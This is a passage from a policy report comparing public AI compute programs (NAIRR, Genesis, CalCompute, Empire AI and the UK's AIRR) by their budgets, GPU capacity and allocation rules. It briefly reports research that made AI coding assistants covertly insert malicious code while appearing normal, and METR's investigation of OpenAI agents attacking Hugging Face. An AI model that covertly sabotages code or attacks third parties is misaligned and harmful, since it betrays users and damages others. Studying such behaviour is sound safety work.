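| All of Horizon's GPUs for six months | 44,000,000 | 190% |

The United States now has an academic machine that could, in principle, train a model on the scale of Llama 3 405B in a little over three months, but only if no other scientists used it during that time. A project with the largest general allocation would use up its hours in about ten days if it could use all 4,000 GPUs at once.

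Llama 3 is also more than two years old. OpenAI's final training runs in 2025 probably took very roughly 790 million H100-hours, about 12,500 times Hubble's allocation and nine times what Horizon's GPUs could supply in a year.

### How far demand exceeds supply

In April 2025 Katie Antypas, who then directed the NSF office responsible for NAIRR, reported more than 600 requests and 350 approved projects in her slides, *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (Antypas, 2025). These figures suggest that nearly six in ten requests had succeeded.

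The share of requests approved is a poor measure of unmet demand. It can overstate unmet demand because some of the other requests may still have been under review, and reviewers reject some because the applicants can't justify the amount of computing they request. It can also understate it, because the committee that matches projects to machines can approve a project but cut its hours, and people who need a thousand GPUs for a month have little reason to apply to a program that rarely has them. A better measure would compare GPU-hours requested with GPU-hours granted.

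Antypas also reported that 80 percent of the partners' contributions were in use, so some were unused. The main shortage is of GPUs, and interviewees told GovTech that it limits both experienced users and newcomers. Some newcomers also don't know which of the many resources would suit their work.

NAIRR grew from 35 projects in May 2024 to more than 800 in September 2026. For most of that time, it grew by dividing a modest pool of compute among more researchers. That is reasonable for a research program, but it doesn't bring any of them closer to the compute of a frontier lab.

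### Where the money is

The operations center is the newest commitment. NSF's call for proposals, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), offered a single award of up to $35 million for up to five years. Bruch confirms that San Diego got the full $35 million over five years, an average of $7 million a year. Some press reports wrongly gave it as $35 million a year.

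This money pays for coordination, a single web portal, user support, training and outreach, not computing power for researchers. Under NSF's terms, the center can't use it to do research, buy or operate the main hardware, or run competitions that select and fund new machines. NSF will review the center's work after two years, and later funding depends on the agency's priorities, the center's performance and whether money is available.

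Money for hardware comes from other budgets, but these are also small next to a lab's. The NSF office that houses NAIRR spent $249 million in total in fiscal 2025, according to slides from NSF (2026). At its planned rate for 2026, OpenAI would spend that much on compute in less than two days. Horizon has a separate construction budget. NSF's *FY 2026 Budget Request to Congress* lists a total of $457 million for the facility, including a visitor center and education programs, with $201 million of it requested for fiscal 2026.

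NSF also announced a program of state and regional AI hubs in 2026, which it describes as a $100 million initiative to widen access to computing power. Under the call for proposals, however, NSF will pay for coordination, training and course development, while each hub's members must find all the money for new computing resources, so estimates of public computing capacity should exclude the $100 million.

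For most of the machines NAIRR uses, then, the program's yearly growth factor (g in the previous section) depends on separate NSF hardware awards and company gifts rather than on a single NAIRR budget.

### Who decides

An applicant for a full allocation writes a proposal of up to three pages. Two or more experts review it, and a committee then matches the successful projects to machines. Applicants hear back within three months and may wait another one to three weeks for an account. They have 12 months to use the allocation and must publish their findings. Applicants for a start-up allocation get a decision within two weeks, but the allocation is capped, covers only one resource and lasts three months at most.

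Those terms suit academic research, but a full allocation comes too slowly for independent testing of new models. A capped start-up grant may be too small to run a large model extensively. No published NAIRR track gives one team most of several machines for months, as a frontier-scale training run would require. Early in the pilot, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, urged a House committee to reserve part of NAIRR for "a small number of big-ticket projects each year", according to AIP. Antypas's slides suggest that the largest projects may require consortia.

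Contributors keep control of their chips. Every provider, including the companies, has a representative on the matching committee. Applicants who ask only for government-funded machines can keep their proposals hidden from the companies. A researcher who wants to study a donor's product without the companies seeing the proposal therefore has to give up all donated resources.

Companies can also choose which research subjects they support, and they can stop contributing. Microsoft offered up to $3.5 million in cloud credits for drug discovery, new materials and chip design through a track called Deep Partnerships, according to AIM-AHEAD's *NAIRR Pilot Deep Partnerships Now Accepting Project Submissions*. Michael and Middelkoop's slides of September 2025 listed Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Nvidia's DGX Cloud, where Hubble ran, as "on pause". All three were still on pause in Dahan's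 slides four months later.

Relying on the government for computing also carries some risk. When the Department of Energy announced the first NAIRR projects, it listed deepfake detection among the priorities. Government Executive reports that from April 2025 NSF terminated large numbers of research grants that officials considered too focused on diversity, including some on deepfake detection. These were ordinary grants, not NAIRR allocations, but researchers who have lost the money for salaries have little use for computing time.

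### Staff and results

The operations center's five leaders come from San Diego and Texas, where they already run national machines and the software that gives researchers access to them. An average of $7 million a year would pay for perhaps 30 people and little else, which is enough for a help desk and a portal.

Even a modest training project like Hubble needs help. Its researchers thank engineers at Nvidia, staff at the San Diego center and members of the nonprofit EleutherAI for advice on training software. One of the San Diego staff, Mahidhar Tatineni, now helps lead the operations center. NAIRR can therefore call on people who know how to support a training run, although NSF doesn't fund the operations center to do one itself.

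NAIRR has decent evidence of success as a research program. Feng Liu of Stevens Institute of Technology told GovTech that his group had relied on a few local GPUs to train models for epilepsy diagnosis. NAIRR cut a training run from a few weeks to a few days, and the group finished its paper. Hongbo Zhang of Middle Tennessee State University needed more computing power for his work on farm robots than his campus had. Research access is meant for users like these. Baker's group is a weaker example, because a Nobel laureate can probably get 5,000 GPU-hours elsewhere.

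Some projects are also relevant to independent safety research. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes a team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette that found a way to make AI coding assistants slip malicious code into programs while seeming to work normally. It also describes the National Deep Inference Fabric, a Northeastern University project that will let researchers examine what happens inside large models as they run. Such a tool could be very valuable for studying open-weight models, but it can't show researchers the inside of closed ones, and OpenAI and Anthropic donate the same kind of access to their models that outside customers have.

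NSF's suggested measures of success for the new center include the numbers of users, students, patents and start-ups, and the share of papers at leading AI conferences that acknowledge NAIRR. The last is a good idea, but Congress could not use any of these measures to judge whether academic researchers are catching up with industry or falling further behind.

### The bill to make NAIRR permanent

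NAIRR isn't permanent in law, contrary to Granted's headline. NSF has chosen to continue it but could stop. In the House, Representatives Obernolte and Beyer's bill, H.R. 2385, would establish it by statute, and a bipartisan group of senators reintroduced a Senate version in 2026. MeriTalk reported in September that the program still had no permanent status.

The bill before the U.S. Congress would also place NAIRR closer to the White House. It provides for a steering subcommittee, and the president's science adviser would review its membership at least once a year and could add or remove members. This might help NAIRR get machines from reluctant agencies. It would also let each new administration directly change who steers the program.

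If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it lapses, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Passing it would make NAIRR harder for an agency to abandon quietly, but it wouldn't add any GPUs, because Congress would still have to appropriate the money. NAIRR's capacity depends more on the annual budgets that the 2027 Congress writes for NSF than on the bill.

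### The Genesis Mission and the Energy Department's machines

The largest federal AI machines are going to a different program, the Genesis Mission, which President Trump set up by executive order in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI. The Department of Energy leads it. According to GovCon Wire's *White House Commits Over $5B to Expand Genesis AI Mission*, more than 15 agencies now take part and have together committed more than $5 billion.

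Much of that $5 billion has little to do with computing power, so the figure is nearly useless as a measure of public compute. NSF's part includes $380 million for automated laboratories and up to $100 million for datasets. The Pentagon expects to commit over $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027, on top of $200 million in 2026, and has centered its contribution on a biosecurity project.

In October 2025, the Department of Energy's Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago announced a partnership with Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle on two machines, Solstice and Equinox. Solstice will have 100,000 Blackwell GPUs and Equinox 10,000, according to the University of Chicago's *Department of Energy announces partnership with Argonne, NVIDIA and Oracle*. Oak Ridge is getting two machines, Lux and Discovery, with AMD chips. When the department announced them the same month, it expected Lux in early 2026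 and Discovery in 2028.

If the Argonne chips match the GB200s in Horizon, the three Nvidia machines compare as follows.

| Machine | GPUs | H100-equivalents | Status | Share of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | 4,000 | 10,100 | GPUs running by July 2026 | 0.6% |
| Equinox | 10,000 | 25,300 | Announced October 2025 | 1.5% |
| Solstice | 100,000 | 253,000 | Announced October 2025 | 15% |

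Solstice would be far more powerful than anything NAIRR has. In theory, it could do the 23-million-hour run in under four days. It would also have more than a quarter of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2025, though OpenAI has grown a great deal since then and Solstice's chips are not yet running.

Control of the chips is less clear. Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA select partners for AI supercomputers* (2025) describes the arrangement as a public-private partnership. Before counting all 100,000 chips as public compute, an auditor would have to read the contract to learn who owns them and how much computing time Nvidia and Oracle keep for themselves or their customers.

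The machines are for the Energy Department's researchers, and the Genesis Mission gives others a way to use them. In July 2026, the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) named 278 projects, of which universities lead 168, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits 4. The awards aren't final until the department negotiates terms with each team. Successful teams will get time on supercomputers at the national laboratories and partner facilities.

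They will also get advanced AI models "made available through industry partners", so Genesis relies at least partly on companies for general models. Its stated purpose is scientific discovery in fields such as nuclear energy, chip design and fusion, and training specialized scientific models easily fits that purpose. Using Solstice to train a publicly controlled general model would be a new mission, and the department's own scientists would lose the machine for part of the year.

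## Funding a state program, from CalCompute to Empire AI

State governments can also pay for public compute, though their budgets are smaller than the federal government's. California passed a law in 2025 to plan CalCompute, but the program still has no machine. New York's Empire AI has run machines for university researchers since 2024.

### What California's law asks for

State senator Scott Wiener first proposed CalCompute in SB 1047, an AI safety bill that would also have required developers to hire outside auditors every year. The California Legislature passed the bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Wiener proposed CalCompute again in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. In February 2025 the bill covered only CalCompute and whistleblower protections, and the transparency rules for frontier labs came later. Newsom signed it that September.

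Section 11546.8 of the Government Code, the CalCompute provision that the California Legislature finally passed, creates a consortium to design a computing cluster but doesn't order anyone to build it. The consortium sits within the Government Operations Agency (GovOps), which oversees the state's technology, purchasing and personnel departments. Its design must include a "fully owned and hosted cloud platform," people to run it, and people to train and support its users. Full ownership seems to rule out a program of borrowed machines like NAIRR. The consortium must also make reasonable efforts to place CalCompute within the University of California.

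The law's stated aims are research that benefits the public and wider access to computing power. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee described the purpose as AI research and safety testing, but the statutory section doesn't mention testing.

The consortium would have 14 unpaid members. The GovOps secretary appoints eight, half of them from universities and national laboratories and half of them technical experts. The Speaker of the Assembly appoints three from labor organizations, and the Senate Rules Committee appoints three from public interest groups. Their report, due by January 1, 2027, must contain:

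1. a survey of the public, private and nonprofit cloud infrastructure California already has;
2. the cost of building and maintaining CalCompute, with possible sources of money;
3. a governance structure;
4. rules for use, including a process for choosing users and projects;
5. an analysis of the state's technology workforce and fair ways to strengthen it;
6. a detailed description of any proposed contracts or partnerships with companies and other nongovernmental bodies;
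7. ways to give priority to the existing public workforce.

The consortium dissolves when it submits its report, so the people who know the plan best would disperse before anyone buys hardware. If CalCompute is established within the University of California, the university may accept private donations for it. The section doesn't limit who can donate, so a frontier lab could help fund CalCompute, which some supporters want as a counterweight to those labs.

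### The clause about money

The section's last clause makes it "operative only upon an appropriation." Until the legislature sets money aside, nobody has to appoint the consortium, and the January deadline probably doesn't apply.

The clause sets no minimum amount. A few hundred thousand dollars for staff and travel would probably be enough to start the consortium, but would leave the cluster unfunded. An auditor should look for two appropriations, a small one for the plan and a much larger one for the cluster.

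CalCompute seems to have neither funding nor a working consortium. SB 53 itself appropriated no money, and Newsom signed it three months into the state's fiscal year. In May 2026 the UC CalCompute Coalition, an advocacy group, reported that the consortium had no members because the legislature had not funded it.

Two legislative budget agendas from 2026 also appear to contain no funding request for CalCompute. The Assembly Budget Committee's *Agenda* (2026) for April 28 includes one request under SB 53, for a permanent post and $360,000 of temporary help at the Department of Technology. The law has that department recommend updates to legal definitions such as "frontier model," so the money was almost certainly not for CalCompute. GovOps asked for $4 million for an education program and $3.6 million for a civil rights office. The Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee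 No. 4 Agenda* (2026), from a month later, lists five GovOps items, none for CalCompute.

Agendas aren't final budgets, and lawmakers later amended the California Legislature's *Budget Act of 2026* (2026), so these documents can't rule out a late addition. But on December 1 StateScoop reported that the state had left CalCompute out of the budget at its May review, and it mentioned no funding since then. In August the State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, an entry in the official register of required reports, listed a due date but no title or filing date. California most likely has no CalCompute money, no statutory consortium and no official report.

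The state could also take back money after appropriating it. In the same budget round, Newsom proposed reclaiming $25 million set aside for a semiconductor center in Sunnyvale, because federal policy had changed and the project was no longer going ahead.

### Other groups that use the name

Several groups call themselves CalCompute, but none is the body the law describes. The coalition campaigns for the appropriation and looks for candidates for the 14 seats. A nonprofit called CalCompute asked donors for about $13,700, including $10,000 to rent computing power, to write the report that SB 53 calls for. A third group, the 2026 CalCompute Consortium, plans to publish a statewide assessment by January 1. All three use the same website, so they are probably one network of people under different names.

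Daniel Romo, who directs this unofficial consortium, told StateScoop that his group formed it with GovOps' approval after the budget left CalCompute out. It includes researchers from seven California universities, and Empire AI also takes part. Its report may be very useful to legislators. But GovOps' approval doesn't make it the statutory consortium, because the Speaker and the Senate Rules Committee would have to appoint six of that body's members.

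The UC CalCompute Coalition's home page adds to the confusion by advertising a platform that does not exist, "a world-class AI Cloud Platform" with storage and AI services, hosted by the University of California.

CalCompute exists only in statute, and it fails each of the checks that would show otherwise. An auditor can read the end of the law for a clause about appropriations, which is easy to miss, then look for a line in an enacted budget that names the program, a list of appointees, and a purchase contract that specifies the number of chips. The quickest check is whether a researcher can apply for GPU-hours today.

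Rather than wait for CalCompute, California's community college system has asked the state for $21 million next year to develop a more independent AI network, according to inewsource's *Why CA universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026). The University of California is considering something similar, though in November it also announced a new deal with OpenAI to give students ChatGPT.

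### What New York has built

Empire AI keeps its machines at the University at Buffalo. It began as a $400 million plan with money from the state, the member universities and private donors. CNYBJ, a business journal in central New York, puts the current total at more than $500 million, of which up to $340 million is state capital funding. Capital funding normally pays for buildings and equipment, so money for salaries and electricity may have to come from elsewhere.

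Empire AI is growing in three phases. The first machine, Alpha, started in October 2024 with 96 processors. A gift from the Simons Foundation paid for it, according to Empire AI's *Who We Are*. The second, Beta, cost $40 million and came online in August 2026, according to UBNow (2026), the University at Buffalo's news service. Beta has 288 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs and 60 nodes of ordinary processors for other scientific work. Empire AI had planned to finish the third phase, a permanent center called Gamma, in 2026, but now expects to finish it by the end of 2027.

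Official descriptions of Beta are generous. Empire AI says Beta has 11 times Alpha's AI training capacity. Beta's GPUs are equivalent to about 730 H100s, which is 7.6 times Alpha's capacity if Alpha's 96 processors are H100s. UAlbany's *Empire AI Beta* gives a closer figure, training "up to 7x" faster. Empire AI also describes Beta's computing power as typical of only the largest technology companies, but it is about 0.04 percent of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

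The cloud company Core42 has expanded its AI cluster in Buffalo from 18 to 60 megawatts. At Epoch AI's conversion rate, this would be between 33,000 and 57,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 45 to 80 times Beta's capacity. The rate is for Nvidia chips and Core42 also uses AMD chips, so the real figure could be somewhat different.

Beta also took a long time to arrive. Columbia University, a consortium member, says the system was awarded in January 2025 and had expected it to come online at the end of May 2026. In the 22 months between Alpha's start and Beta's, Empire AI's total capacity grew less than ninefold. A lab that quadruples its capacity every year would have grown nearly thirteenfold in that time.

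Still, researchers want to use Beta. More than 300 projects were waiting for it when it launched, according to SUNY, the state university system. If they shared it equally, each would get about 8,400 GPU-hours a year, which is less than one GPU running full time and a sixth of the amount requested in NAIRR's model application.

Users get access to Beta through the member universities. At the University at Albany, faculty, staff, postdocs and students can use it if their projects fit Empire AI's mission of responsible research for the public good. Columbia's projects on Alpha included work on foundation models, language processing and scientific discovery. All of this access is for research, and Empire AI provides it well by the standards of a public program.

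### What $200 million would buy

Suppose California gave CalCompute $200 million over five years, or $40 million a year. The total is well below New York's $340 million, and the annual amount is about twice what the community colleges want for next year. A large state could plausibly find this money, though not easily.

Beta's $40 million price gives a realistic figure of about $139,000 per GPU, including the other processors and everything else in the purchase. That is about four times what SpaceXAI paid per chip for Colossus, but most of those chips were older and weaker, and SpaceXAI bought them in bulk. The other, rougher assumptions are that electricity costs 20 cents a kilowatt-hour, that cooling and other overhead add 30 percent to the power the computers draw, and that the University of California already has a building it can adapt.

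| Item | What it buys | Cost over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | 850 Blackwell GPUs at Beta's price | $118 million |
| Electricity | About 3 megawatts, day and night | $26 million |
| Staff | About 30 people, at $7 million a year | $35 million |
| Building work, repairs and reserve | | $21 million |
| **Total** | | **$200 million** |

The 850 GPUs equal about 2,150 H100s. The comparison below again uses an idealized run on the scale of Llama 3 405B.

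| Machine | H100-equivalents | Share of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 | Time for the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | About 96 | 0.006% | 27 years |
| Beta | 730 | 0.04% | 3.6 years |
| CalCompute with $200 million | 2,150 | 0.12% | 15 months |
| Horizon, the academic machine in Texas | 10,100 | 0.6% | 3 months |

California would have an excellent university cluster, three times the size of Beta, but with about an eight-hundredth of the capacity OpenAI had a year ago. The cluster would use up the whole five-year budget.

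Better bargaining would make little difference. If the state could buy computing power as cheaply as SpaceXAI did, the same money would cover roughly 3,000 H100-equivalents. Renting wouldn't help either. After paying for staff, the state would have $33 million a year, enough to rent about 1,900 H100-equivalents at $1.95 an hour each, and that price is for far bigger contracts than California would sign. The law's ownership requirement therefore reduces capacity little, and it prevents cloud companies from turning CalCompute's users away.

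A staff of thirty is reasonable for a machine of this size, but the state would have to find them. California's Department of Technology had to advertise twice for a company to operate its new broadband network because the first attempt, in 2024, drew too few qualified bidders. The difficulty of finding qualified operators is a good reason to prefer the University of California, which already employs the San Diego team behind NAIRR's operations center.

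### Which goals a state can reach

A state can widen research access, as New York has, but it can't train a model near the frontier. Even if Empire AI spent its whole $500 million on hardware at Beta's price, it would have about 9,100 H100-equivalents, or half a percent of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025.

A state needs less computing power for independent testing and safety research, and it has another way to contribute. If CalCompute reserved a tenth of the 850 GPUs for safety research, those GPUs could support about 30 projects a year the size of Hubble, the study of memorization that NAIRR supported. The projects would have to use open-weight models or models the researchers trained themselves.

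Cash may be more useful than chips for evaluating closed models. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) describes an investigation by the evaluation group METR into an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to run the company's models. CalCompute's chips couldn't have run them, but the state could have paid for the credits with 1 percent of CalCompute's budget for one year. METR then wouldn't have needed free credits from the company it was investigating.

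A state can also require companies to submit to testing. In November 2026 GovOps recommended making independent testing mandatory throughout a model's training, development and deployment. According to StateScoop, GovOps also recommended a publicly owned CalCompute where independent researchers could test advanced systems, which is a clearer purpose than the one in SB 53. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) gave more prominence to emergency shutdown powers and limits on AI that designs its own successors than to the cluster. Newsom leaves office in January, and Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation.

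GovOps would pay for CalCompute with a surcharge on the fees that AI developers pay to independent verification organizations. This would spare the general budget, but it looks hard to raise enough this way. A 10 percent surcharge would raise $40 million a year only if developers paid $400 million a year in verification fees. The state also has until January 2028 to certify the first of these organizations under another new law, SB 813. If Becerra wants a computer before then, he will probably have to ask the legislature for money from the general budget.

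## Paying for and allocating machines in the UK

The UK has already bought its machines, unlike California. The AI Research Resource (AIRR) is a group of publicly funded supercomputers that British researchers, public bodies and smaller companies can use for free. It opened in July 2025 with Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol and Dawn at the University of Cambridge. The government plans to make AIRR twenty times larger by 2030 and to build a separate national supercomputer in Edinburgh.

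### The machines that are running

Isambard-AI cost £225 million. It has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each containing one H100, or about 5,450 H100-equivalents. That is more than seven times the size of New York's Beta and about half the size of Horizon in Texas. According to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*, it went from concept to operation in under two years, compared with the three to five years typical for a machine of this scale. It is housed in modules that look like four large shipping containers joined together, rather than in a building.

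Dawn has 1,024 Intel chips. In April 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament how many chips each site had on three dates, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Date | Isambard-AI, Bristol | Dawn, Cambridge |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Under construction | About 400 Intel chips, for early users only |
| July 2025 | 5,448 Nvidia chips | 1,024 Intel chips |
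| April 2026 | 5,448 Nvidia chips | 1,024 Intel chips |

AIRR didn't grow in its first nine months. Even if each Intel chip matched an H100, the two machines together would have had under 6,500 H100-equivalents, or 0.4 percent of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025.

An expansion at Cambridge has since added to this. In January 2026 the UK government announced £36 million to raise capacity there sixfold by the spring (*Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful*, 2026). The new machine, Zenith, uses AMD chips. The University of Cambridge has officially launched it, and researchers are already using it to improve IceNet, a system that forecasts Arctic sea ice. Zenith probably opened after April 27, since Narayan's answer of that date didn't mention it.

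The sixfold rise in Cambridge's capacity is hard to verify because neither the announcement nor the university's account of the launch gives a number of chips. Six times Dawn could be as much as 6,100 H100-equivalents, which would make Cambridge bigger than Isambard-AI for a sixth of the price. At the price New York paid for Beta, £36 million would buy only about 350 GPUs, or roughly 900 H100-equivalents if AMD's chips are about as fast as Nvidia's Blackwells. Zenith may be larger than that, because UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, also helped pay for it. The government may also have rated the new chips at a lower precision than the old ones, which would exaggerate the increase. If Cambridge's capacity did rise sixfold, AIRR now has just under 12,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.7 percent of what OpenAI had a year ago.

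### Committed and promised money

In 2023 the Conservative government announced a very large supercomputer for Edinburgh and a big expansion of the AI Research Resource (AIRR). Labour won the election in July 2024 and a month later dropped both the £800 million Edinburgh project and the £500 million AIRR expansion, saying that the Conservatives had never budgeted the money. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) recounts the long argument between the two parties that followed. Isambard-AI, which was already under construction, went ahead.

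Ten months after the cancellation, the same Labour government revived the Edinburgh machine with up to £750 million. In July 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) set out the whole program in its *UK Compute Roadmap*, promising up to £2 billion by 2030, including over £1 billion for AIRR.

These sums come from a spending review, which sets departments' budgets for several years. They are firmer than sums announced in a press release, but Parliament must still approve the money each year, and a later government can hold a new review. The Starmer government, which published the roadmap, left office in 2026, but its compute projects have survived so far.

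The interruption delayed the Edinburgh machine, which DSIT had planned to have online in 2027. EPCC, the university's supercomputing center, started the procurement only in July 2026, expects to name the winner in early 2027 and hopes to open the service in early 2028 (EPCC 2026). UKRI is closing ARCHER2, the current national supercomputer, more than a year before its replacement arrives, a decision that EPCC's director, Mark Parsons, calls inexplicable. Some of ARCHER2's users will presumably look for time on AIRR instead.

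The new computer room will supply 24 megawatts to the Edinburgh machine. At Epoch AI's conversion rate for 2025, that is enough for about 23,000 H100-equivalents, and newer chips would do more with the same power. But the machine will serve all of science, including traditional simulations of weather and aircraft, so only part of it should count as AI capacity.

AIRR is getting its own £750 million machine, separate from Edinburgh's. The government announced it in June 2026, and Reuters' *UK sets out $1.5 billion AI hardware plan with supercomputer, chip funding* (2026) gives 2030 as the deployment date. The machine will combine established chips with novel ones. Of the £750 million, £400 million is for chips, including a £150 million advance commitment to buy novel chips from start-ups and British firms. In December the government announced more than £140 million for three British chip companies,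 according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million* (2026). This probably uses up most of the advance commitment.

| Project | Amount | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | £225 million | Running since 2025 |
| Zenith | £36 million, plus money from UKRI | Running |
| Edinburgh supercomputer | Up to £750 million | Building under construction, no supplier for the computer |
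| Mixed-chip AIRR supercomputer | £750 million | Due in 2030, with funding awarded to three chip companies |

OECD's *AI Research Resource (AIRR)* (2026) puts the government's commitment to the Bristol and Cambridge sites at over £350 million by 2030. Together with the awards to chip companies, this brings the AIRR funding that is spent or fairly firm to about half a billion pounds. Most of the remaining funding depends on a machine the government has not yet built.

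The spending is also weighted toward the end of the decade. DSIT expects AIRR investment to exceed £300 million (about $400 million) in 2029. OpenAI planned to spend that much on compute every three days in 2026.

### What twentyfold growth would achieve

DSIT measures AIRR's capacity in "AI exaflops" and plans to increase it from 21 in 2025 to 420 by 2030. Isambard-AI's chips reach 21 exaflops only at the "sparse" rate that chipmakers advertise, and manage about 10.8 at the ordinary 8-bit rate. If the target also uses the sparse rate, 420 AI exaflops is about 106,000 H100-equivalents, and converting it at the ordinary rate would wrongly double that number. SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 had 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024.

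The budget is at least plausible. Nineteen more Isambards at the original price would cost £4.3 billion. If chips keep becoming 30 percent more cost-effective each year, the same capacity would cost about £1.15 billion after five years, close to what DSIT has promised. But spending that much on capacity would leave little for electricity and staff, and novel chips may be worse value than proven ones.

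Whether the UK would be catching up depends on how fast everyone else grows. The growth formula used for the hypothetical program above gives the answer in three steps:

1. Twentyfold growth in five years is about 1.8-fold a year, since 1.82⁵ is roughly 20.
2. If the world's AI capacity tripled every year, it would grow 3⁵, or 243-fold, over the same period.
3. AIRR's share of world capacity would change by 20 ÷ 243, which is a fall of about twelvefold.

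Tripling every year is a little faster than Epoch AI's recent estimates. At 2.5-fold a year, AIRR's share would still fall about fivefold. The UK would lose far more ground under DSIT's own forecast, published in its roadmap, that demand for compute at the frontier of AI will rise 10,000-fold by the end of the decade.

Assuming smooth growth is also generous. AIRR didn't grow at all in its first nine months, and its biggest new machine isn't due until 2030, so for most of the decade it will be further behind than the formula implies. Its machines are already slipping in the TOP500, a ranking of supercomputers. In the year to November 2026, Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th and Dawn from 92nd to 117th, and the ranking leaves out many of the companies' AI clusters.

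### How projects get time

DSIT's roadmap divides AIRR among general users, research on the government's scientific priorities, and two government bodies that have their own access. It favors "big bets over small wins" and says AIRR will be open to all, but capacity "will not be spread thinly."

**Open routes.** General users apply through the AIRRPortal website. Their projects must take place in the UK and aim to benefit it, and free computing time for companies must comply with subsidy law. The routes differ mainly in the size of their grants. The last column of the table divides each route's largest grant by the time allowed, to show how many chips a project could run continuously.

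| Route | Meant for | Largest grant | Time allowed | Chips running nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | First-time users and people testing their code | 10,000 GPU-hours | 3 months | 5 |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized companies developing a product | 20,000 GPU-hours | 3 months | 9 |
| Innovator | Larger research partnerships | 150,000 GPU-hours | 6 months | 34 |

An Innovator grant on Isambard-AI provides more than twice the H100-equivalent computing time that NAIRR gave the Hubble project, but these grants aren't always available. The OECD listed the Innovator route in April 2026, while the University of Cambridge's *Dawn* currently offers only Gateway and Rapid Access, with routes for larger projects to follow.

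**Priority missions.** DSIT plans structured calls offering medium- or long-term access for the government's priority subjects, such as fusion, materials and medical research. An early call, the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), opened on June 30 and closed a week later. University and public-sector research groups answered 17 questions about short projects in fundamental AI research, biosciences, materials discovery, or defense and national security. A panel of independent AI researchers then judged the proposals.

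Applicants needed experience using GPUs for frontier AI research and had to show that a shortage of compute rather than expertise was holding them back. That is sensible for a machine still in testing, because novices would have wasted much of its computing time. It also produces the pattern Davies and Vipra warned about, in which public machines go to people who already know how to use them.

**Start-ups.** The Sovereign AI Unit is a £500 million government venture fund for British AI companies. It chooses which companies to support, and each can get up to one million GPU-hours, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. The first recipients include Cosine, which makes a coding assistant, and Prima Mente, which applies AI to biology.

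A grant of a million GPU-hours would let a start-up use all 5,448 of Isambard-AI's chips for 184 hours, or under eight days. In practice, a company would use fewer chips for longer, for example 500 chips for twelve weeks. At the bulk price of $1.95 per GPU-hour, the grant is worth about $2 million, though a small company would have to pay more for the same computing time.

The grant provides 4 percent of the compute needed for a training run on the scale of Llama 3 405B, and uses 2 percent of what Isambard-AI could supply in a year of continuous operation. Six full grants would take up an eighth of that capacity, a large share for a machine that hundreds of academic projects also use.

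The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. DSIT guarantees it dedicated access for testing models and analyzing risks, and lets it decide how to use its time. AISI therefore avoids the months-long queue that is the worst problem with NAIRR's terms for a tester. But the roadmap gives no number of chips or hours for the guarantee, so Parliament can't tell whether AISI has a tenth of Isambard-AI or a single rack, or whether its share shrinks when the start-ups want more.

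### Who uses the machines

Universities have been the heaviest users. Salmon, citing an evaluation by the consultancy London Economics for the government, reports that 43 of them ran 414 projects. The evaluators found that AIRR had enough capacity for its users during the study period. They also saw signs that demand was beginning to reach the machines' limits, particularly as the Sovereign AI Unit allocated more computing time.

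The number of projects doesn't show how the GPU-hours were divided, because one start-up with a full grant can use as many hours as a hundred Gateway projects. An auditor would need GPU-hours by type of user to learn who benefits from AIRR.

Official estimates of total British demand are not much help here. Salmon also describes a study by the consultancy Technopolis, which estimates that current demand is 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year and that national programs meet about 15 percent of British demand for advanced compute. These can't both be measures of the same thing, because 15 percent of 33 billion is about 5 billion hours, roughly a hundred times what Isambard-AI can supply. The 15 percent may be a share of users rather than of computing time. The demand figure also looks odd, since 33 billion hours would keep 3.8 million H100s busy all year, nearly a quarter of the AI capacity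 that was probably running worldwide at the end of 2025.

### The government's aims and the critics' case

The government mainly wants economic growth, scientific discoveries and British AI companies that stay in Britain. It doesn't present AIRR as a rival to the frontier labs. DSIT expects public machines to make up "only a small share" of the country's computing power, with private data centers providing the rest, and the Sovereign AI Unit lists a partnership with Anthropic among its early achievements. *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost* (Saran, 2026) likewise describes a government that knows it can't match big technology companies on cash and compute.

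AIRR succeeds in widening research access. Most users in London Economics' survey thought the benefits outweighed the effort of getting access, and about two-fifths said it had led to new innovations, products or services. Users tend to rate free computing time favourably, so the research projects are better evidence than the survey. Projects on Isambard-AI include language models that cover Welsh, Gaelic and Cornish, and a study of skin tone bias in apps that detect skin cancer, both of which commercial labs have little reason to prioritise.

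The UK has gone further than the United States or California in supporting independent testing by guaranteeing AISI, a public body, time on machines run by a public university. AISI can use them to test open-weight models without anyone's permission, but it still needs the labs' cooperation to test closed ones.

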